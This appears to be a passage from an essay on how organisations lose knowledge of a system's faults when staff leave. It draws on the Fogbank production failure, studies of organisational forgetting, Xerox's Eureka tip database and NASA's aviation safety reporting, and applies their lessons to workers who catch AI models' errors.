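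For a mistake like this one, the team would do better to have the project automatically reject any change to an old migration. That would work even if the agent ignored the instruction or everyone forgot why it was there. The team should still record the reason in the documentation for human programmers, because the database will still run each file only once, however good the agents become.

Lee could have left a similar note beside the script. It would record that Copilot could not read the full log in 2025, list five questions about the log with their correct answers, and include instructions to ask Copilot those questions, using the full log, whenever Microsoft changes the model. If Copilot answers them all correctly on several attempts, the university can probably retire the script.

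## Fogbank and the evidence on what leaves with experienced staff

Lee could have told a successor why the script worked, but the people who made Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, could not have fully explained why their process worked. It depended on an impurity whose importance they had not recognised. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making Fogbank around the end of the Cold War. By 2000, when the government decided it needed more, most of the makers had gone. A new team worked from the old records, but the material it produced failed.

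Fogbank's composition and purpose are still classified. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts think it is an aerogel (an extremely light solid) that sits between the two stages of a thermonuclear weapon.

### Eight years to make it again

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The fullest public account of what went wrong is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

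When the programme began in 2000, NNSA already knew about the loss of knowledge and listed Fogbank among its highest risks. It had kept few records of how Y-12 made the material in the 1980s, almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities. NNSA drew up a sensible three-part plan but did not carry out any part of it properly.

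| What NNSA planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process | The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. |
| Practise in the pilot plant during construction | NNSA moved the money to other weapons after 2003. It paid for more work in 2004, but did less than it had planned. |
| Develop a substitute that was easier to make | NNSA dropped the idea early on and returned to it only in March 2007. |

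NNSA gave up on the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet it had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong, a lesson that had cost more than $300 million. NNSA also gave up on the substitute because the Navy preferred a material that had been through real nuclear tests, and because NNSA could not prove with the computer models of the time that a substitute would behave in the same way.

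In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories. NNSA still missed its September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead, which it finished a year later.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby. (Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but they seem to count the $23 million twice.)

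The loss of the original staff was only partly responsible for the $69 million cost. GAO mostly blames management, and points out that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the opening of the new plant. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the plant's construction and could not settle a dispute about which safety rules applied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that poor planning contributed at least as much to the trouble as the lack of trained staff. But NNSA needed two years for relearning only because so few people still knew the process, and poor management then used up half of that time.

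### An impurity that nobody had asked for

Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to TWZ's summary, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a new plant that met modern health and safety requirements. The Fogbank they made was purer than the original but did not work.

Chemjobber (2011), a blog about the chemical industry, quotes the technical part of the article. The team found that some impurity levels were much lower than they had been historically. Fogbank's later production steps depended on one particular impurity, which slightly changes the material's form and structure, so the lower levels were a problem even though chemists would normally welcome them. The original developers had designed those steps around material that happened to contain the impurity, without realising that the steps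 needed it. According to Los Alamos, they had set only a maximum for it, so a batch containing almost none would have met the specification.

The new team now adds the missing ingredient on purpose and monitors the result. NNSA recertified the process in 2008.

The manufacturer of the Buncefield switch could have told customers why the padlock mattered, but nobody at Y-12 could have explained what the impurity did. The old purification method left enough of it in the material, and the makers had no reason to ask what would happen if it didn't. Their knowledge was not even tacit in Polanyi's sense, since there is no sign that they noticed the impurity without being able to say so.

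Keeping the original staff might therefore not have been enough. They could have run into the same failure in the new plant, with its better purification. They would probably have recognised it sooner, because the original scientists had noted similar failures, but we can only guess how much sooner.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints a list of questions and answers in which NNSA rejects GAO's statement that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material. NNSA concedes that retirements "further complicated the task" and says that any new production line for such a complex material will have problems. The agency was defending its reputation, but it was partly right. It seems to have had a recipe, though it had never known why the recipe worked.

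The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing with Graham Spinardi (1995), argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is lost if no new generation of designers learns it from the old one. Building the weapons again would then partly mean reinventing them. Fogbank fits this prediction in outline, although it concerned manufacture instead of design, and the old generation could not have passed on the decisive fact.

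### What an exit interview can recover

People cannot report a cause they never identified. If someone had asked a retiring Y-12 chemist how to make good Fogbank, she might have said to keep the impurities below their limits. That advice would have been correct at the time, but it would have encouraged her successors to do what later caused the problem.

An interviewer would have learned more by asking what she had seen than by asking why the process worked. She could have described batches that failed, what had changed shortly before, and which steps or suppliers the plant had never dared to change. Her answers would have given the new team a list of differences between the old plant and the new one, which might have included the more thorough purification, though they would not have identified the impurity.

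The team solved the problem by comparing its impurity levels with historical ones and reviewing the development records. It could make the comparison only because someone had measured the impurity decades earlier and the figures had survived. Old measurements and samples can therefore be worth keeping even if nobody yet knows their use. An interview records what the departing person thinks is important, which at Y-12 would not have included the impurity.

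Secrecy makes this kind of investigation harder because fewer people are allowed to see the evidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its National Security Research Center as one of the ways it preserves knowledge, and the same magazine covers the classification teams who protect that knowledge. Most employers face a milder version of this conflict when they delete old data to protect customers' privacy.

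An operator can also compensate for an AI's weakness without knowing it. Suppose an insurance clerk uses a language model to summarise claims. She finds the scanned forms hard to read, so she types the main details into the model instead. The model would misread a reference number in the form's footer as the sum claimed, but she never discovers this because she leaves the footer out. Her successor is comfortable with scans and uploads the whole form, and some of the summaries give the wrong sum.

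If asked about the model's faults, the clerk would truthfully say that it has no trouble with sums. She might not mention the typing, because she regards it as a habit of her own. Someone who watched her work for an hour would notice it, as would someone who had kept both her inputs and the model's outputs and could compare her inputs with her successor's. Ordinary logs would miss the typing for the same reason they missed the pipe analysts' trick, although the analysts were aware of what they were doing.

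### How fast organisations forget

GAO says that NNSA spent part of the $24 million for Pantex on maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. Economists and management researchers have tried to measure how quickly factories lose know-how in such conditions.

The usual starting point is the learning curve. The more units a factory has made, the less labour each new one takes. A simple learning curve counts every unit ever made, so a ship built three years ago contributes as much experience as one built last week. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let old experience fade:

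*K*ₜ = λ*K*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

*K* is the stock of know-how, measured in ships' worth of experience, *q* is the number of ships built this month, and λ is the fraction of last month's stock that survives. If λ is 1, no know-how is lost, and the formula is the ordinary learning curve. If λ is 0.75, a yard that starts the month with a stock of 100 and builds 10 ships ends it with 85, so its know-how shrinks even though it is still building. If λ is 0.95, the yard ends the month with 105.

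The researchers applied this to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, standardised cargo vessels, during the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75 a month, so a yard that stopped building would keep 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its stock after a year.

Later estimates are much lower. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same wartime programme and estimated the loss at roughly 4% to 6% a month. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner whose output rose and fell sharply, and found a loss of about 4% a month, or 39% a year.

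| Estimate | Kept each month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 0.75 | 18% | 3% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships (middle of his range) | 0.95 | 74% | 54% |
| Benkard, TriStar | 0.96 | 78% | 61% |

The first and second rows describe the same shipbuilding programme, which is a good reason not to quote the 3% figure on its own. That figure is also extrapolated from month-to-month changes in yards that were busy building ships.

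Researchers cannot observe *K* directly, so they infer it from labour hours. If a factory slows down and its next units take more labour than the ordinary learning curve predicts, they attribute the difference to forgetting. A steel shortage or a design change could also raise labour hours, and researchers who don't allow for this will mistake the increase for forgetting.

A 97% loss of know-how would reduce output by less than 97%. Suppose labour per ship falls by 20% each time the stock of know-how doubles. Dropping to 3% of the stock means halving it about five times, and each halving multiplies the labour by 1.25, so a ship would take about three times as many hours as before. At Benkard's rate of loss, it would take about 17% more hours. Either increase would be expensive, but the yard could still build ships.

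The model assumes that the value of old experience fades towards zero. But experience of an AI system can become harmful after an update, as it could for the players in Bansal's game, and no value of λ between 0 and 1 can represent that.

### Whether departures explain the loss

Workers came and went in large numbers at the shipyards during the war. To test whether this turnover explained the lost know-how, Argote and her colleagues added hiring and departures to their model, and neither had a clear effect on productivity. Benkard thought that layoffs and turnover were a likely cause of the loss at Lockheed. That is plausible, since the company shed workers when orders fell and had to train others when orders recovered, but his 39% is the plant's whole loss, and he did not measure how much of it was due to people leaving.

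The shipyards may have escaped because they had divided the work into simple, standardised jobs that a newcomer could learn quickly. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) found something similar in four years of monthly data from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service, but turnover did much less harm where managers insisted that staff follow the chain's prescribed procedures closely.

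The researchers did not assign procedures to stores at random, and a manager who insists on them may also be better at training newcomers. Still, the explanation makes sense, because a new employee who can follow a procedure for unpacking and shelving a delivery does not need to have met the person who used to do it.

However, a company could train every newcomer in the official procedure and still lose any operators' workarounds that the procedure leaves out. Insisting on the procedure might even make a useful workaround less visible, or stop a newcomer from rediscovering it. The Fogbank team, too, had followed a procedure, as far as the records allowed. Ton and Huckman's result is encouraging for an employer whose procedures already cover where the AI goes wrong and what to do about it, but few of the organisations in the earlier cases had such procedures.

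These studies also suggest that a manager should not wait for resignations before trying to preserve know-how. If know-how fades in a yard whose workers stay, an operator who spends six months on another project may lose some of her feel for the AI's errors. Exit interviews would not record that knowledge before it fades, because she has not left the organisation.

### Job cuts attributed to AI

Companies that replace staff with AI systems could provide better evidence, because they remove the people who know the work just as they start to depend on a machine. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls to its staff by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.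 The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

In August the bank reversed the decision. It apologised, accepted that the jobs had not been redundant, and said it had not considered everything relevant to the business. The affected employees could keep their jobs, move to different ones or leave.

The bank clearly misjudged how much work the AI had taken over, but the dispute was about the number of calls. Neither side published figures on how often the bot gave wrong answers, or on whether the 45 people had been catching its mistakes. The bank also reversed its decision within about a month, so there was little time for anyone's knowledge to disappear.

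Surveys suggest that other employers have had regrets. In a survey of senior managers commissioned by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, and published in 2025, 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies, which is about one in five of all the managers surveyed. Orgvue stands to gain from this result because its software is meant to help companies avoid such mistakes. Managers can also regret redundancies for reasons other than lost knowledge, such as the cost or the effect on morale.

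Employers who regret layoffs don't often seem to rehire the people they let go. Visier, another company that sells software for analysing workforces, examined the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because it counts what companies did. But the data comes from Visier's own customers and includes layoffs of every kind, so it can't show how many people lost their jobs to an AI and were then asked back. People who do return may have forgotten part of what they knew, or may find a different version of the system.

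None of this evidence measures the loss of knowledge about an AI's faults. The shipyard and aircraft studies measure labour hours, Ton and Huckman measure the performance of shops, and the figures on job cuts record decisions and opinions. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect such a loss but gives no rate for it.

An employer could directly measure what it loses when an experienced operator leaves. Before she goes, it could show her the AI's outputs on 200 past cases with known answers, including 40 that the AI got wrong, and ask which she would reject. Her successor could take the same test after one month and again after six. If the AI stayed the same and she caught 32 of the 40 errors while he caught 12, the employer would know roughly what it had lost and could use the errors that only she caught to teach him.

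## Xerox's Eureka: a shared database of technicians' fixes

In the 1990s the photocopier company Xerox began to collect its repair technicians' knowledge while they still worked there. It set up Eureka, a database where they shared fixes that were not in the manuals. The technicians repaired the machines rather than using them, but like the operators in the earlier cases, they knew about faults that their employer did not know about.

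Eureka grew out of the work of Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In the 1980s he took the technicians' training course and went with them on service calls, and he later described their work in *Talking about Machines*. According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), Xerox's official position was that technicians only needed to be able to read and use hand tools, because the manual would direct everything they did.

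### What the manuals left out

The manuals were decision trees. Technicians ran a test and, depending on the result, ran another or replaced a part. The manuals didn't explain what the tests were for. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand traces this design to the years after the Vietnam War, when fewer technicians arrived with military training and Xerox planned to hire less skilled people.

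The engineers who wrote the manuals could include only the faults they knew about, and copiers kept developing new ones. Xerox designed one model, the 1075, for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers needed six or seven times as many.

When the manual failed, technicians told each other stories about similar faults. In one that Orr recorded, a 1075 kept shutting down with the error code E053. The cause was a short circuit in a dicorotron, one of four parts that control the electrical fields used in copying. On older machines, a short like this burned out a circuit board. Xerox had since fitted a new board that survived the short, but now the machine crashed and displayed E053, which could have many causes. The manual's page for that code did not mention dicorotrons. Occasionally the machine also displayed a second code, F066, and the page for that code directed technicians to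 the dicorotrons. The man telling the story and a colleague had spent four hours on the fault before they saw F066.

The new board had the same effect as an incompatible update. It was an improvement, but technicians who knew the old signs of a shorted dicorotron had to learn new ones.

Xerox could have added "check the dicorotrons" to the page for E053, but listeners also learned from the story that the advice applied to machines with the new board, and that they might have to let the machine crash several times before F066 appeared. Orr and Crowfoot argue that a story combines a fact about the machine with the situation in which somebody found it to be true, so listeners can judge whether their own case is similar enough. Listeners also know how good the storyteller is at the job, and can ask about anything they didn't follow.

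Some stories were about causes outside the machine. Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, retells one about a copier that suddenly began making very faint copies. The technician found nothing wrong with it and finally changed the toner, which solved the problem. A user then mentioned that he had refilled the bottle himself with toner for a different machine, in which all the electrical charges were reversed.

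But each story usually reached only 10 or 15 of the company's 24,000 technicians worldwide, according to Tom Ruddy, Xerox's director of knowledge management for customer services, in destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips*.

### From a private note to a published tip

According to *Communal knowledge sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow, 2011), PARC first tried to help the technicians by building an expert system, an AI program that would diagnose faults by applying experts' rules. Technicians who were shown it in 1991 called it ingenious but said it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix.

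The developers decided to collect fixes from the technicians instead. They knew technicians wrote notes in their manuals, against company rules. One technician kept his manual clean for the quality inspectors and worked from a private "cheat sheet".

In Eureka, a fix went through five steps:

1. A technician wrote a "tip" under three headings: problem, cause and solution. One tip dealt with coated paper that jammed in Tray 3 while the copier displayed a message that the paper was too narrow. In fact the sheets were going in crooked. The author advised loading them with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught". As a last resort, he suggested an antistatic fluid that would last for 10,000 to 15,000 copies.
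2. A local expert on the machine helped the author to improve the tip.
3. Technicians and engineers who specialised in that type of product accepted or rejected it, removed duplicates and consulted other experts if they disagreed.
4. Xerox published the tip with the names of its author and checkers.
5. Other technicians searched for it and tried it. According to KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, each tip built up a success rate as people used it. Readers with questions could contact the author, and technicians kept pruning and updating the database.

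### Who checked the tips, and what authors got

The most experienced technicians, known as "tigers", did much of the checking. Advising colleagues was already part of their job. Technicians tended to distrust anything from head office until someone they knew had confirmed it, and the tigers' involvement helped to overcome this. The checking was partly the company's idea. Orr says that the company insisted on approval by technical authorities, and he wondered how many people this discouraged from writing.

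Xerox France offered to pay for tips. The technicians who helped to design the system refused, because they thought payment would encourage people to submit as many as possible without much regard for quality. They asked for their names on the tips instead. Xerox had not always given credit. One technician had phoned in a suggestion, heard nothing for six months, and then saw it in a company bulletin under the name of the person who had taken his call. He never submitted another. With Eureka, the author of one tip got a standing ovation from his colleagues at a meeting in Canada.

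The technicians also had a reason not to share. Xerox compared the performance of its districts, so a technician who helped another district could make his own look worse. Cullen's economic model predicts that people in this position will not share what they know. For some technicians at Xerox, the chance to show off to colleagues around the world seems to have outweighed the risk to their district's standing. However, they were not giving away their only valuable skill, since a technician who shared one fix could soon find another.

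### Why it started in France

American managers saw no value in the project and refused to fund it. Its French leader, Olivier Raiman, found support at Xerox France, which shared the cost with PARC. The developers later admitted that they had chosen France partly because head office was not watching. France also had Minitel, a national computer network with five million terminals, which technicians could use to reach the database.

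Two of Eureka's developers, Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen, published a history of the system in 2002. According to the summary in Cox's *Reproducing Knowledge* (2007), the lack of management support forced the team to design Eureka with its users. When managers did accept it, they wanted it in use so quickly that they cut the joint design work short. For the American launch in June 1998, Xerox sent CDs to field managers to hand out, with no hands-on training, and use spread slowly. Some technicians in Minneapolis had been keen enough to take the Canadian version without permission before the launch.

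Even after the launch, Xerox gave technicians no paid time to write or check tips. The developers also complained that no formal process fed the tips back into the manuals, although KMWorld reports that this had begun for some products.

### How far the results agree

The largest published figure is an estimate by Xerox, which the repair-management software company ServiceMax repeated when Eureka was about 20 years old.

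| Source | What the figure covers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, described by Brand | 40 French technicians with Eureka and 40 similar ones without it, over two months | About 10% less spent on parts and 10% less service time |
| KMWorld | Xerox France | Parts use and labour costs down by more than 5% |
| Brand | Canada | Maintenance costs down by 5–8% |
| Ruddy, in destinationCRM | Calls on which technicians used Eureka | About 5% less time and 5% less spent on parts |
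| Ruddy, in destinationCRM | Forecast for the whole company | 150,000 calls saved a year, worth $6–8 million |
| ServiceMax | Eureka's first 20 years or so | More than $100 million saved |

Nearly all of these figures come from Xerox or the people who built Eureka. The French test is the best evidence because it had a comparison group. But it was short, and the developers matched the two groups themselves instead of assigning technicians at random. Other measures, such as how often technicians had to go back to a customer, did not differ significantly between the groups.

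The percentages may not be consistent. Ruddy estimated that technicians used Eureka on about 20% of their calls. If they saved 5% of the time on those calls, they saved only about 1% overall, compared with 10% in the French test. He did say that Eureka helped most on very long calls, but even if the calls with Eureka took up half of all working time, the overall saving would be 2.5%.

The 150,000 calls are also doubtful. KMWorld gives the same number, but for problems that technicians would solve with Eureka, at an average of ten per user per year. Ruddy's article mentions about 15,000 active users, which would make 150,000 problems a year. If the forecast came from this calculation, it counts every problem solved with a tip as a call saved, although the technician might have found the answer anyway. The forecast values each call at $40 to $53. At $6–8 million a year, savings would pass $100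 million after 13 to 17 years, so the last two rows of the table are consistent, but Xerox may have calculated the later figure from the earlier one.

The sources agree most closely on the share of technicians who wrote tips. KMWorld reports that more than 250 of the 1,300 service engineers in France did so, or about 19%. Orr also puts the share at about 20%, and a Xerox manager quoted in KMWorld's *Xerox from internal solution to KM product* estimated it at 25% worldwide.

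### Why most technicians wrote nothing

Orr watched technicians use Eureka in Montreal and Vancouver. Almost all had found it useful, but few had written a tip or expected to. After ten years on a machine, they considered their own methods unremarkable and could not easily tell which parts would interest a stranger. Writers also have to guess how much readers already know, because they cannot see when a reader is lost, as they could when telling a story in person.

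One technician, who had 21 years' experience and had previously worked as an adviser to other technicians, solved a difficult problem while Orr was there and sent in a tip that evening. Another, with only a few years in the job, enthusiastically described two recent fixes to Orr in detail. When Orr asked about writing them up, the technician's voice went flat, and he said he supposed he should, for "fifty dollars or something". Apparently, payment for tips had not ended everywhere. This technician's knowledge was not tacit, since he had just explained it, and Xerox could have collected it by sending someone to listen and take notes.

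Orr concluded that Eureka was not working for most technicians. Although a database can be useful with far more readers than authors, any of the 80% who wrote nothing might have been the only person who knew about some fault. Orr also feared that managers would assume Eureka had taken care of sharing knowledge and forget that technicians still needed to talk to each other.

In an earlier project, technicians in the Denver district got two-way radios, which let them discuss faults with their whole team while working alone or driving. The district manager kept other managers off the radios. After six months the technicians said the radios helped with diagnosis, morale and training newcomers. Xerox then considered paying for more radios by employing fewer technicians, which would have given technicians little reason to share faster ways of working. One technician later called the radios and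 Eureka the two best things Xerox had ever given them.

### How the story changed in retelling

Cox compares Orr's book with a case study that the business school INSEAD published in 2000 for teaching managers. In Orr's account, technicians diagnose problems by talking, and much of what they know is about customers. In the case study, knowledge consists of technical fixes that individuals enter in a database and experts approve. The case study also leaves out the managers' resistance, and it puts a long passage about senior managers' ideas before the part on Eureka, so readers will probably assume that the managers started it.

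Xerox had reasons to prefer this version. It was selling products based on Eureka, and in 1996 it had hired a public relations firm that recommended using PARC's research to improve the company's image. Cox relied on published accounts and had no direct knowledge of Xerox. He complains that managers who read the simple version will buy a database and expect it to replace technicians' conversations, but he does not claim that Eureka failed.

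Accounts of Eureka's best-known success differ. Technicians in São Paulo were about to replace a $40,000 copier when a tip from Canada saved it. KMWorld says the technicians found the tip and replaced a 90-cent connector. According to destinationCRM, they had worked on the machine for three days and called a hotline. Ruddy, who was in Brazil to set up the local version of Eureka, then found the tip, which was to clean a fuse contact. Both versions support the idea that a cheap fix can be worth sharing, but only KMWorld's shows technicians finding one themselves.

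### What would carry over to AI

Eureka's practices of checking tips and crediting their authors should also work for tips about an AI's faults. An experienced operator can try a tip before colleagues rely on it, though with a language model she should repeat the test several times. If a tip carries its author's name, readers know whom to ask, and the author has a reason to correct it when it goes out of date, as some participants in Song's experiment wanted to do. Programmers who keep instruction files for coding agents could add the author's and checker's names to each entry.

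The "cause" heading would be harder to fill in. A technician can see that paper is feeding crooked, but often nobody knows why a language model makes a particular mistake. The tip could give a repeatable test instead, as the entry about database migrations does. Success rates would also be less reliable, because someone who follows a tip and gets a fluent wrong answer may record it as a success, whereas a copier technician soon finds out whether the machine runs.

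Eureka also depended on thousands of people meeting the same faults. If one user in 100 meets a particular fault each month, Xerox's 15,000 active users would have 150 chances a month to use the tip for it. An office of 20 people using an AI model would have one chance every five months. If the provider retires the model after 6 to 12 months, the office will use the tip once or twice, which may not justify the time spent writing and checking it. Many employers use the same AI models, so sharing a database could make it worthwhile, but their prompts and data differ, and they may not want competitors to see what goes wrong.

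Copiers also stayed in use longer than AI models do. KMWorld says a new generation of office equipment came out about every 18 months, but customers kept the old machines, and technicians still needed the tips for them. Tips about a retired AI model are useful mainly as tests for its successor.

Putting names on tips also works well for clever fixes, because technicians want colleagues to know who found them. But an operator who discovered a fault by letting a bad answer through may not want her name on the report, and will need protection more than credit.

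## Aviation's confidential reports of errors and near misses

American pilots who report their own mistakes have had some protection since 1975. It came about because of an accident that a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped six weeks earlier. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. A controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach". They took this to mean that they could go straight down to 1,800 feet, although that height was safe only nearer the airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, they began the descent about 44 miles out and hit Mount Weather, in Virginia, about 25 miles out. All 92 people on board died. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation.)

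The earlier crew, from United Airlines, had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they realised this only after landing, and told their company. United, which had recently started a programme that took anonymous reports from its crews, warned its other pilots about the approach. CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) says the FAA also heard about the incident. But nobody had a reliable way to pass such a warning to other airlines.

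The crew had spoken up, and within six weeks United had turned what they learned into institutional knowledge, which few of the organisations in the earlier cases managed at all. But the knowledge did not spread beyond the company. Other people had seen part of the problem too. The official accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, says that various organisations had been worried about the phrase "cleared for the approach" for several years.

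In spring 1975 the FAA launched a national reporting programme, which it planned to run itself. The FAA's original form promised no disciplinary action against people who reported within five days. But pilots would have been reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA decided that more people would report to a neutral body, so it asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

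### From a report to a warning

Anyone may report a mistake or a hazard, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for breaking a regulation if she reports it within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it. The FAA can still find that she broke the rule. The protection from penalties does not apply if she acted deliberately, if the FAA has found another violation in the past five years, or if the case involves a crime, an accident or doubts about her competence.

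Two analysts read each report within five working days. They are mostly retired or active pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA stamps the date on the strip at the top of the form that carries the reporter's name, and sends the strip back as proof of the report. It keeps no copy of the strip, removes anything else that could identify people, and then destroys the original report. After that, nobody can ask the reporter another question, whereas a Xerox technician could contact the named author of a tip. However, NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

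If a report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it cannot order them to act. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives examples from 2023. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. Another alert concerned a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA found that a pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, and arranged a correction.

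The rule about deliberate violations matters for workarounds, because people use workarounds on purpose. Suppose a pilot knowingly skips a required step because the equipment handles it badly, and reports this to NASA. The FAA cannot use her report to punish her. But if it learns of the violation another way, she can't claim the protection she would have had for an honest mistake. A similar rule at Buncefield would have given more protection to a supervisor who failed to notice a stuck gauge than to one who chose to fill a tank past its alarm.

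### What the number of reports can show

The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, CALLBACK (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and sent out 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

Most reports now come through airlines' own reporting programmes rather than directly from the people who wrote them. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projects about 126,000 reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded by airlines. Company programmes like United's, which in 1974 could warn only its own pilots, now feed a national one. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report.

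The number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens. CALLBACK counted 2,568 reports in March 1996, less than a third of the figure for February 2026, but flying has not become three times as dangerous. Forwarding airline reports would be enough to raise the count. Report counts can also mislead when comparing two faults in the same year. Suppose one fault occurs 1,000 times a year and pilots report 2% of cases, while a more frightening one occurs 100 times and they report 40%. NASA would receive 20 reports of the first and 40 of the second, so the rarer fault would look twice as common.

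NASA also warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether the reports are true. The public database holds only a selection of the reports, about 7% according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

Successful compensations are especially likely to be missing from these reports. A pilot who corrects the computer's mistake before it affects the flight has broken no rule, so the promise of leniency gives her no reason to report it. She may still report the fault as a hazard, unless she has got used to it.

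### How pilots make up for cockpit automation

Much of what pilots have to correct comes from the flight management system, a computer that stores the route and can guide the autopilot along it. The autopilot has many modes, such as keeping to a planned path or holding a chosen speed. Some mode changes happen without any action by the pilot. For example, the system may switch to holding speed if the aircraft can no longer keep to its planned path.

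Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the resulting surprises in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (1992). They collected airline pilots' descriptions of problems with the flight management system and watched crews learning to use it. The pilots handled routine tasks well, but many did not fully understand how the system's modes worked. These gaps mattered most in unusual situations with little time to think. Two years later, Sarter and Woods found similar gaps when they tested 20 experienced pilots in a simulator. In the terms used for AI, these pilots knew the system less well near its error boundary than well inside it.

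A fatal crash in Missouri in 2004 shows how dangerous such a gap can be. The crew of a small airliner had climbed to 41,000 feet using an autopilot mode that holds a chosen rate of climb. In thin air, an aircraft may not have enough power to hold that rate without losing speed, and the autopilot will let the speed fall. Investigators concluded that the crew had misused this mode and left the aircraft dangerously slow.

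Sarter and Woods later joined the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, in which regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers reviewed these problems for the FAA. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) updated a study by the FAA (1996). The group combined several kinds of evidence because each had a different weakness.

| Evidence | Amount | Main weakness |
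|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports, 2001–2007 | 734 | People chose what to report and wrote from memory. |
| Accident reports | 26 | Investigators often could not establish what the crew had intended. |
| Reports on major incidents | 20 | They concentrated on what went wrong. |
| Observations of normal flights | 9,155 | The group saw combined results and a sample of the observers' notes. |
| Interviews with airlines, manufacturers and a training organisation | 18 organisations | The answers were opinions. |

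Members read each accident, incident and ASRS report and recorded on a standard form which systems were involved and what had gone wrong. They then counted the problems and looked for those that tended to occur together. The percentages apply only to these cases, which members had picked because they involved automation or control of the flight path.

The report's first finding is that pilots often reduce risks, and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". Some of this reliance is official, since regulators may approve less precise equipment on the assumption that pilots will make up the difference. For example, if an aircraft does not automatically correct its computed position at the runway, the pilots can check on the map before takeoff that the position is within 1,000 feet of the right place. Some of the holding patterns stored in the flight management system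 are also wrong, and pilots are expected to check them, although the correct details may be on a different chart from the one they are using.

Unlike the Buncefield supervisors' alarm clock, these compensations are known to the organisation and planned for. Others depend on the individual. Crews who called out and cross-checked each change of mode, as the procedures required, were still sometimes confused. The crews who avoided confusion worked out in advance what the autopilot would do, and discussed it in more detail than the procedures required.

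The finding rests on accidents, incidents and interviews. The group did not count how often pilots compensate for a machine's faults, but it learned that only one flight in ten goes exactly as the crew first entered it into the computer. This shows how much pilots adjust, though many of the changes must be due to weather or traffic.

Pilots can also lose the manual skills they need when the automation fails, as Bainbridge warned. According to the accident reports, poor manual flying was a factor in more than 60% of the 26 cases. Almost every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines do not usually measure those skills.

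### Watching ordinary flights

The observations of normal flights came from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). In these audits, an airline lets trained observers sit in the cockpit on a random sample of its flights. They record the crew's errors, difficulties such as bad weather, and how the crew dealt with both. If there is time, they also ask the pilots what confuses them about the aircraft. The working group found no other source that deliberately recorded what pilots did well.

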